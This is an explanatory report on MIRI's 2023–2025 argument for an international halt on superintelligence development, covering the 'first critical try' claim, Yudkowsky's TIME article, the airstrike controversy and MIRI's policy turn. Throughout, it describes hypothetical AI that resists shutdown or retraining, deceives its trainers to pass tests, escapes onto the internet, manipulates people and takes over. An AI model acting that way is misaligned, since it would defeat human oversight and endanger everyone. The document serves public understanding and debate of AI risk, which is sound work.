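# From "no retries" to a halt: MIRI's public case for stopping AI development, 2023 to 2025

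## The claim that superintelligence allows no second attempt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that studies the danger from artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about such AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the problem of making such AI safe (MIRI, 2024). In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

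Between 2023 and 2025, MIRI called on governments to halt work towards superintelligence worldwide and indefinitely. Its central claim was that people get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, because a failed attempt would leave nobody able to try again. With other new technologies, people can usually try again after a failure.

Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, includes economic, scientific and military abilities in this definition. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including in situations where they cannot check what it does or correct it. Most of the difficulty lies in those situations. A system can give the answers its developers hope for on an ethics test without having the values being tested, and it may obey only as long as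 obedience serves its goals.

### Learning from failure

Most engineering improves through failure. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal tore, and found that repeated pressurisation had fatigued the skin around its openings. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and other manufacturers learned from the findings. The crashes killed everyone aboard, but other people were left to find the fault and correct it.

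AI developers depend on this kind of learning more than most engineers do because of how they make their systems. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes how engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, which an optimisation algorithm then adjusts over months as it processes trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights as a programmer reads ordinary software line by line, so developers find out what it does largely by running it. When it does something they dislike, they change the training and run it again.

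MIRI accepts that this works for present systems but gives a reason to expect it to stop working. For almost any goal, an AI is less likely to succeed if people switch it off or give it a different goal. An AI that is good at removing obstacles will therefore tend to treat both as obstacles. People can also build a rival system, and they use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for its own goals. Developers can retrain a weak AI that has the wrong goals, but on MIRI's account a superintelligent one would have both a reason to remove humanity and the means to do it. Nobody would then be left to learn from the failure and try again.

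Yudkowsky calls the point at which this begins to apply the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill or permanently disempower humanity if it is misaligned. A system may be able to do this damage well before it reaches full superintelligence. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky lists several kinds of system that would qualify. One is an AI that can break out onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Another is an AI that can manipulate people as if they were machinery, given any two-way channel to them.

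### What the claim covers

The most exact statement of this claim is in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares use "Before" for the period when AI is too weak to kill people or resist correction, and "After" for the period when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to align an AI Before, using evidence they can gather safely, and the alignment then has to hold After. They cannot test it first under the later conditions, because a failed test there would be the catastrophe itself. This report uses "no retries" to mean that a failure on the first critical try cannot be corrected, because nobody would be left to correct it.

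Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn from weaker systems. *AGI Ruin* grants that people can gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill them, and another page of the supplement, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, repeats this. They also do not think alignment is impossible. In 2022, Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work. He thought that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. As an example of such a method, he cited a change in how researchers build neural networks. For decades they used a complicated and fragile component, the sigmoid function, before they found that a much simpler one, the ReLU, worked far better. A field with unlimited attempts eventually finds these simpler methods, but he expected that people would still be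 using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky's standard of success is also lower than readers tend to assume. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that alignment in the sense he cares about has been solved if anyone survives.

The claim also does not include an estimate of the probability of failure. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 0.1, twenty attempts give a chance of about 88 per cent, and people who learn between attempts would do better. With no retries, *n* is 1 and the chance of success is *p*. An engineer who thought *p* was 0.999 could accept the claim and still go ahead without much worry. MIRI is alarmed because it combines the claim with a very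 low estimate of *p*. Its research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon and aggressively.

### Why tests on weaker AI may mislead

The estimate is so low partly because Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it would do if it could take over. In the supplement, they ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country, perhaps after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do in command of an army. An AI under test likewise has no real option of taking over.

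Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it can take over, and train it to decline. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would prove the method only on AIs dim enough to be fooled. Researchers might instead study the AI's internal workings and predict how it would behave once it really could take over. That prediction depends on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable or design their own successors, and the theory would get its first real test only at that point. Engineers sometimes get a space probe right without a full test, because they have well-tested tools and thoroughly understand the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research has nothing comparable.

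Some faults may not appear early. Yudkowsky's example in 2022 was an AI that behaves well to deceive the people training it. If this fault is about the median of all the alignment problems of superintelligence in order of appearance, he wrote, then about half of the problems appear only after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later faults early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in a realistic form, and find remedies that still worked on a far more capable system. The figure of half follows from the assumption about the median and was not measured, but the underlying point, that a deceptive system spoils the tests meant to catch it, does not depend on it.

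The weak point in this argument is the line between Before and After. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp break. If capability grows in small steps, the last safe model may closely resemble the first dangerous one, and developers could use each generation to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that they suspect machine intelligence has thresholds, but that this is a guess and their argument does not depend on it. They argue that whether progress is slow or fast, AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many ways from the first ones past the point of no return.

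Gradual progress would shrink the gap in capability that a safety method has to cross, so there would be fewer surprises. It would not remove the difference in Bob's situation, because at some stage taking over becomes a real option. How much that difference matters when the two models are otherwise nearly alike depends on how AI systems work, and neither Kraus nor the book can settle that by argument.

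A participant in the discussion of *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected stronger AIs to displace it later. People would then probably survive a real attempt and learn from it. The same participant adds that an AI with a 95 per cent chance would still be a new situation. That seems right, and it suggests reading "first critical try" as a period of rising danger in which people survive some failures, and "no retries" applies in full only to later ones that leave no survivors.

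### 2022: the claim without the demand

Yudkowsky had reached this view before MIRI asked any government for a halt. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The date and title were a joke, but the pessimism was real. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would earn about one bit. The post gave advice on honesty and staying calm but proposed no policy for governments. Yudkowsky expected that if the more careful companies stepped back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

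*AGI Ruin*, published two months later, gives the reasoning behind that expectation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with the broad abilities of a person. Yudkowsky argued that people cannot simply decide not to build it, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, he argued, five others would be able to as well. If the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. The 2022 essay therefore mentions a worldwide halt as a condition, but Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to bring it about.

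Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to align an AGI strong enough to perform a "pivotal" act, one large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example was burning all the GPUs in the world, which he said he did not advocate and offered only as a rough measure of the power needed. This requirement made the single attempt harder still, since a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the next developer. *On AGI Ruin*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, observes that the rapid spread of AGI to other groups would force humanity to solve the problem both quickly and on the first try, and that this combination turns a very hard problem into a nearly impossible one. Mowshowitz found the rapid spread plausible but was not confident of it. Yudkowsky treated the time limit and the need to succeed on the first try as separate constraints, and thought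 either alone would be a grave threat by historical standards.

A halt is aimed at the time limit, and governments need something they can measure to impose a halt. The usual candidate is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight in the model per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs up to 990 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need about five weeks, though in practice the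 run would take longer because chips do not reach their rated speed during training. A run of that size takes a large building and a great deal of electricity, which is why a legal limit on FLOP looks enforceable. However, FLOP measure only the calculation used, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were using the claim to argue that Earth should back off from the problem entirely. In the supplement they imagine aliens who promise Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and destruction if it fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's mechanics, and have made many successful predictions with it, ask for permission to launch. A regulator ought to refuse, because Mercury's orbit departs very slightly from the theory, and the theory fails near the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any real regulator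 would see this, and that doubt is part of their reason for backing off. It is a judgement about institutions that the no-retries claim does not include, so the claim alone does not lead to a halt. In 2022 the same claim had led Yudkowsky to look for a pivotal use of AI, and until shortly before its change of course MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement.

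## The TIME article of March 2023: "Shut it all down"

On 29 March 2023, a year after he announced "death with dignity", Yudkowsky used an article in TIME to ask governments for a worldwide halt, which he had earlier treated as out of reach. He was responding to an open letter that had appeared the same day.

The letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, two weeks before. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would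 write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the open letter on the first day, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By August 2026 the number had reached 31,810. The demand was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published two days later, explained that the organisers did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

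Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter was about AI that competes with people, and the risks it listed included propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation. Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He said he would back a short pause if anybody had a plan for survival that needed only six months, but he knew of no such plan.

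### The argument for stopping

Yudkowsky writes that if somebody builds a superintelligence by anything like present methods, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He allows that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, but says this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a kind of AI that does not consist of huge arrays of numbers nobody can interpret. Without these, he expects an AI that does not do what people want and does not care about them or any other sentient life. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, simply because it had other uses for their atoms.

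Yudkowsky expects people to lose a conflict with a superhuman AI completely, as a ten-year-old would lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program. He thinks confining the AI to computers would not help for long, because laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and an AI could use such a service to build artificial life forms. He also says nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie, so an AI laboratory might cross one without noticing.

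None of this follows from the no-retries claim. The forecast of extinction also depends on the premises that present methods produce an AI indifferent to people and that such an AI would win a conflict with them. Yudkowsky mostly asserts these premises in the article, having argued for them at length in *AGI Ruin*. He attributes the forecast to "many researchers steeped in these issues" but does not say how many. Some readers who followed the field objected that his near-certainty was extreme even among people who took the danger seriously.

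More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky writes that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. He does not derive this estimate of 30 years or more from anything about alignment research. The history of AI is a loose guide to how long a well-funded safety effort would take, because for much of those 60 years researchers had slow computers and little money. Still, 30 years is sixty times as long as the six months the letter proposed, which shows how far he disagrees with it.

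He brings in the single attempt only at this point. If people get superhuman AI wrong on the first try, he writes, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". With no retries, people have to finish the estimated 30 years of safety work before the first critical try. Airlines, by contrast, carried passengers throughout the decades in which crashes like those of the Comet taught engineers how to make flying safe.

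If a failure cannot be corrected, people can avoid relying on luck only if researchers know how to align a superintelligence by the time somebody builds one. A six-month pause delays the building by at most half a year, so it changes the outcome only if alignment would otherwise have come less than half a year too late. If alignment takes 30 years, for example, the pause makes the difference only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive between 29.5 and 30 years from now. In practice knowledge accumulates gradually, so an extra six months might slightly improve the odds of success, which fits Yudkowsky's remark that the pause would be an improvement on the margin. Since nobody knows how long alignment will take, he wants a halt with no end date.

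The argument also depends on *B* being smaller than *A*. Yudkowsky gives no date for superintelligence in the article, but he writes that progress in AI capabilities is running "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment and in understanding what happens inside these systems. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2100 could accept both the 30 years and the single attempt and still see no need for a halt in 2023.

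He also thinks no one is using the time well. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he writes that hearing this should make any sensible person panic. In his view, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all. He does not explain in the article what is wrong with OpenAI's idea, but one reason may follow from his argument that people get only one attempt at alignment. An AI capable enough to solve the problem may itself be dangerous if misaligned, so people would have to align it before it could help them. This reasoning fails if a weaker, safely correctable AI could do most of the research, a possibility Yudkowsky does not discuss in the article.

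He writes that the whole field would close tomorrow if engineers held artificial general intelligence even to the standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars. As a sign of how lightly the industry took the matter, he cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had boasted in February of making Google "dance" by adding AI to the Bing search engine.

The call for governments to act rests on a separate premise about competition, because the no-retries claim makes the outcome worse but does not explain why the laboratories cannot stop by themselves. Yudkowsky writes that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but believe that others would carry on if they resigned, so they keep working. He calls this a collective action problem, in which each person's choice makes sense given what the others do, but everyone would prefer a different outcome. An outside authority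 can change this by binding everyone at once.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason to stop that does not depend on extinction. He argued that because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is self-aware, developers might create conscious beings with rights and treat them as property. He thought GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness from its training text. If GPT-5 were as large an advance as GPT-4 had been, he wrote, nobody could justifiably say even that it was "probably not" self-aware. He presented this as an aside and based his demands on the danger of extinction.

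He also explains why he was making the case to the public. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he had heard nothing as sensible in 20 years of trying to persuade people in the industry. He quotes an email from his partner, whose daughter had lost her first tooth as GPT-4 was passing standardised tests. He writes that once people in the field are grieving that a child may not grow up, the time for political manoeuvring over a six-month pause has passed.

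### What governments would have to do

The demands take up only a few paragraphs:

- Governments would impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- They would shut down all the large GPU clusters, the computer farms where developers train the most powerful AIs, and all the large training runs.
- They would set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it over the coming years as training algorithms become more efficient.
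- They would track all GPUs sold.
- They would immediately make multinational agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving to other countries.
- If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, they would fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
- They would state openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear countries accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

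Yudkowsky considers one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where they talk or plan. He would drop this exception at once if it complicated the agreement. If the United States moves first, he wants China to see that it is trying to prevent a danger to everyone, not seeking an advantage.

The article gives no figure for the ceiling, does not define a "large" cluster, and does not specify who would inspect datacenters or decide when to lower the limit. Lowering the ceiling over time would nevertheless address a real problem, because a fixed limit weakens as training methods become more efficient. Suppose the law allows 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and researchers then find a method that needs half as much computation for the same result. A developer could now legally train a system that would previously have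 taken 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To keep the same systems out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and keep cutting it as methods improved.

Yudkowsky rejects a military exception because of his claim about alignment. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an army gains nothing by owning one, and he writes that the technology "can have no true owner". He wants the halt to be worldwide because he expects the AI to kill people everywhere, whichever country built it.

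The airstrike proposal comes from applying the "no retries" argument to enforcement. Governments can usually respond after an agreement is broken, by imposing sanctions or withdrawing their own concessions, and the prospect of this deters other violators. If a violation produces a superintelligence that kills everyone, nobody is left to respond. The members would therefore have to stop the project before it succeeded, by force if other means had failed.

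But a GPU cluster is only a place where somebody might build a dangerous AI. The project might fail, its owners might stop in time, or the machines might be doing something else. The case for a strike therefore depends on how likely that cluster is to cause extinction. Let *q* be the probability that the cluster would cause extinction if governments left it alone, *r* the probability that bombing it would start a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Assuming the strike would remove the danger from the cluster, it lowers expected deaths when *q* is greater than *r* × *f*. If *r* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.5, that threshold is 0.05, so somebody who puts *q* at 0.9 would favour the strike, while somebody who puts it at 0.01 would not.

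Counting deaths in this way ignores the fact that survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, whereas nobody would recover from extinction. This favours Yudkowsky's position, because a reader who gives great weight to future generations might accept the strike at a lower value of *q*. But *q* would still have to be high enough to justify a serious risk of nuclear war, and the no-retries claim does not show how high it is.

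### The dispute over force

Many readers took the airstrike sentence as the main point of the article. Futurism, a technology news site, summarised Yudkowsky's remedy as shutting everything down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. Others accused him of calling for violence, and some claimed he wanted nuclear strikes. He replied in two addenda, on 30 and 31 March.

In the first, he argued that calling for a law differs from calling for violence, although every law rests on force. People who break laws go to jail, and police may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that governments mean to enforce may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to a war. Yudkowsky said he had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein that a writer ought to admit such consequences. He said his frankness was meant to help critics argue, if they wished, that his treaty did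 not justify the force it would require. To illustrate the distinction between law and violence, he described a city councillor who enforces restrictive building rules. He thought such rules wrong, but he did not endorse shooting the councillor, and he considered it a misuse of language for someone who did so to call the councillor violent.

This answers the accusation that he was encouraging individuals to attack AI companies, since he had written about governments acting under an agreement. Some critics made a broader objection, which it does not answer. They considered an airstrike violent whoever orders it, and compared the proposal to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They were asking whether governments should attack another country for building computers, and the fact that most state force is lawful does not settle that.

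A related objection was that treaties bind only the countries that sign them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, places no obligations on countries outside it. Attacking a non-signatory's datacenter would therefore impose one group's decision on a country that had never accepted it. In his second addendum, Yudkowsky conceded that an alliance announcing such a policy would be doing something extraordinary, but he thought it unavoidable because a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible.

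He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He argued that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The strike shows that a state can destroy a facility in another country without starting a general war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and historians disagree about whether the attack slowed its weapons programme or spurred it on. The United Nations Security Council condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter, which makes Osirak an awkward example for someone defending lawful force. An alliance could change what international law permits, but it would have to do so before it could rely on the comparison with police and courts.

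The charge of nuclear brinkmanship was partly a misreading and partly a serious objection. Yudkowsky had not proposed using nuclear weapons, and in the second addendum he wrote that the taboo against their first use still made sense to him. He meant that an alliance should be willing to destroy a datacenter with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened a nuclear response. For example, if Britain, the United States and China believed that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone, they would have reason to attack it even if Russia was certain to retaliate. Yudkowsky thought it much safer for Russia to know this in advance, and said that a lack of clarity about such matters had started both world wars.

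His critics doubted that the threat would work. They imagined the reverse case, in which China orders the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its datacenters bombed. Washington would probably assume that China was bluffing, and would fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It might hide its datacenters and speed up its research. China would then have to back down or start a war. A clear warning prevents a war that would start through misunderstanding, but it does little when the other side understands it and refuses to comply.

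The critics also argued that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would be willing to try other means first, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips or spending vast sums on alignment research. They added that if the mere existence of a cluster could lead to an attack, false intelligence about one could start a war, as false claims about Iraqi weapons had done. Yudkowsky's coalition would be in a stronger position than China in the example, because it would include most of the great powers and apply the same ban to itself, which makes compliance more likely, especially from a small country. But the danger of false intelligence would remain, and the threat is weakest against a large nuclear power that stays outside the agreement.

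### *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he explained more fully how lawful force differs from unlawful force. In a state that works well, force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can predict it and avoid it, for example by paying their taxes. He wanted a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, so that governments would seldom have to use force to uphold it.

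He then argued that individual violence could not prevent extinction. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, its owners would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. He contrasted this with a campaign against coal, in which blocking one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. A ban therefore has to apply everywhere, and only governments acting together could achieve that.

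This argument has the same structure as his case against the six-month pause, which was that a short delay has little value if alignment is decades away. But he had granted that a short pause was better than none, so the short delay cannot be his whole reason for rejecting violence. He also gave a practical reason in the post, that violent factions lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, whose agreement a worldwide ban would need. He reported that leaders on his side were begging their followers to remain peaceful, and wrote that he wanted Altman to survive along with everyone else.

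A commenter on the post agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but questioned whether states always provide it, since governments can suspend their own rules and punish people arbitrarily. The commenter cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament justified fighting Charles I by accusing the Crown of breaking established norms. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states. An international ban would also have to include states that don't function well, and its members would need some way to keep one another's use of force within the rules.

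In the post he defended his 2023 wording. TIME had given him one day to write the article, but he had tried to phrase the airstrike sentence carefully. He thought the words "rogue datacenter" showed that he meant a breach of a ban already in force. He accused some opponents of inventing quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" datacenters. He gave the new example of North Korea, which he said was believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified, and that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea closed it. He did not expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, but he would not spare the datacenter because of that risk.

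Two other passages differ from the article. In 2023 he had written that people do not get to learn from a failed first try, but in 2026 he wrote that they "don't necessarily get unlimited retries", which leaves open the possibility that people survive some failures. He also asked governments to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of datacenters and allow their use only under international supervision, whereas the article had asked them to close every large cluster. His new proposal summarised the draft treaty that MIRI had by then published.

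### The White House and after

The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day of its publication, on 30 March 2023. The Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the open letter wanted. She referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had issued the previous October, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then told her that an expert from MIRI had predicted that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped indefinitely, and asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good".

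The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She again mentioned the comprehensive process and said the administration had seen the letter and understood the concerns behind it. She did not respond to the demand for an indefinite halt. According to Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*, she ended the exchange by thanking him for the drama. The article had brought the prediction to the government and the national press, but the government answered with an existing policy on civil rights, privacy and safety.

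People who already worried about AI disagreed over whether the article had helped. Some feared that talk of airstrikes would discredit more modest proposals and make it harder to work with AI companies. Others thought that the public had long deserved to hear how serious some researchers thought the danger was, and that a frank demand would make smaller ones easier to accept. Laughter at one briefing is poor evidence for either view. MIRI republished the article on its own website.

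Yudkowsky did not think governments would do what he asked. In the 31 March addendum, he wrote that he had spent 20 years trying to make sure people had other options, and that he still expected everyone to die. He had described what he thought survival would take in case large numbers of people ever decided to live. He wrote that a coalition of nuclear powers could then decide to impose the halt, even if Russia refused to join.

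## MIRI's turn from research to policy and communications in 2024

Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article under his own name, but in January 2024 MIRI adopted the article's central demand as the organisation's first aim. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, announced the change in MIRI's strategy update and explained that the shift had begun during 2023.

MIRI had changed course several times before. After it gave up trying to speed AI up and took on the alignment problem, it spent the years from about 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in clear reasoning and the risk of human extinction. In 2013 it turned to Agent Foundations, a mainly mathematical research programme on how a machine can reason and make decisions about a world it is part of. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme, most of it unpublished. The researchers hoped to find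 a new basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights of present systems. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this programme had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's own execution. Part of the trouble was that it moved too slowly. Alignment researchers were working to a deadline, he wrote, so it made sense to drop a slow project and look for one with a real chance. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views.

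### Why a halt became the less unlikely route

Bourgon wrote that MIRI had changed its mind about an international halt for two reasons. One was that it had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and made it more plausible that developers could build world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.

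The other was that people outside the field had begun to listen. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) recalled that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. The TIME article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on the worst risks from AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking each of them for their probability of doom.

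This is good evidence that the issue was getting attention, but much weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt. The company heads who signed the statement went on building more powerful systems, and a senator doesn't commit himself to anything by asking for a probability. MIRI also interpreted some of the signs generously. Harlan Stewart, who revived its newsletter in April 2024, wrote that the TIME article had prompted "concerned questioning" at the White House, but the press secretary and the reporters laughed during the briefing he was describing.

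Bourgon thought the new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Seth Herd, an outside observer, wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that the strategy looks absurd on the surface because MIRI is trying to stop all AGI research while expecting to fail. He thought it made sense as the least hopeless option for people who put the chance of doom above 90 per cent. He added that almost everyone else who has thought seriously about the danger gives a lower figure, including researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who know the arguments well. Someone who thinks alignment research will probably succeed could reasonably respond to the same events of 2023 by continuing that research.

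The update listed three objectives for MIRI. The first, policy, was to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The second was communications, mainly to support the policy objective. The third was research, which now included work in support of policy as well as work on alignment. MIRI thought the alignment work would probably not succeed in time unless a halt gave researchers longer.

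If governments were not ready to act, Bourgon wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided they had to. In its May 2024 definition, MIRI added that controls on computing power should be international and that the procedures for using them should be quick. An off switch is a much easier request than a halt, because a government that doubts the danger can support it without agreeing to stop development.

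An off switch helps only if somebody uses it before the first critical try, and Yudkowsky had written in TIME that nobody can calculate where the dangerous thresholds lie. Bourgon thought a major AI disaster short of extinction might alarm policymakers, and wanted the groundwork ready by then. If no such disaster comes first, governments could have a working off switch but never see a reason to use it.

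### Nine years against thirty

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, as defined in a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most said less than ten years, but one said 52, which pulled the mean up.

Yudkowsky had written in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take 30 years or more. If that work started in 2023 and took at least 30 years, it would finish in 2053 or later. The median answer put AGI in 2032, at least 21 years before the work would be done, and the mean answer put it about 15 years before. The researcher who answered 52 years expected AGI 22 years after 2053, but most of the others expected it before the work could finish.

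Both numbers are uncertain. The 30 years are Yudkowsky's guess based on the history of AI, and the poll records the opinions of a small group of people who chose to work at MIRI. AGI as Metaculus defines it may also arrive before or after the first system that could disempower humanity. But even if AGI took twice as long as the median answer and the safety work took a third less time than Yudkowsky supposed, the work would still finish two years after AGI arrived.

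With no retries, researchers have to finish the alignment work before anyone builds AGI, because nobody would be left to use a safety method that arrived in 2053. Only a drastic slowdown would give them enough time. At half the expected speed, AGI would take 18 years and alignment would still be 12 years late. For AGI to take 30 years instead of 9, developers would have to spend all three decades working at 30 per cent of the pace MIRI's researchers expected.

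Alignment researchers could also close the gap by working more than three times as fast, but MIRI's own experience had left it with little hope of that. Soares and Yudkowsky had even come to think that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, which would probably make the work take more than 30 years. The demand for a long halt depends heavily on these estimates. Someone who accepted the poll and agreed that there would be no retries, but thought alignment would take 10 years, would find a gap of one year and might be content with a short pause.

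### The May 2024 communications strategy

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, explained MIRI's communications strategy, which aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba expected ordinary legislative bargaining to weaken any strong bill into an ineffective compromise. She thought legislators would pass and enforce sufficient laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

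Duleba's distrust of compromise fits the numbers above, which imply that alignment would come many years too late even if a law halved the speed of AI progress. But those numbers might be wrong, and a weaker law could then give people the years they needed. She partly allowed for this by asking governments and laboratories for the off switch in the meantime.

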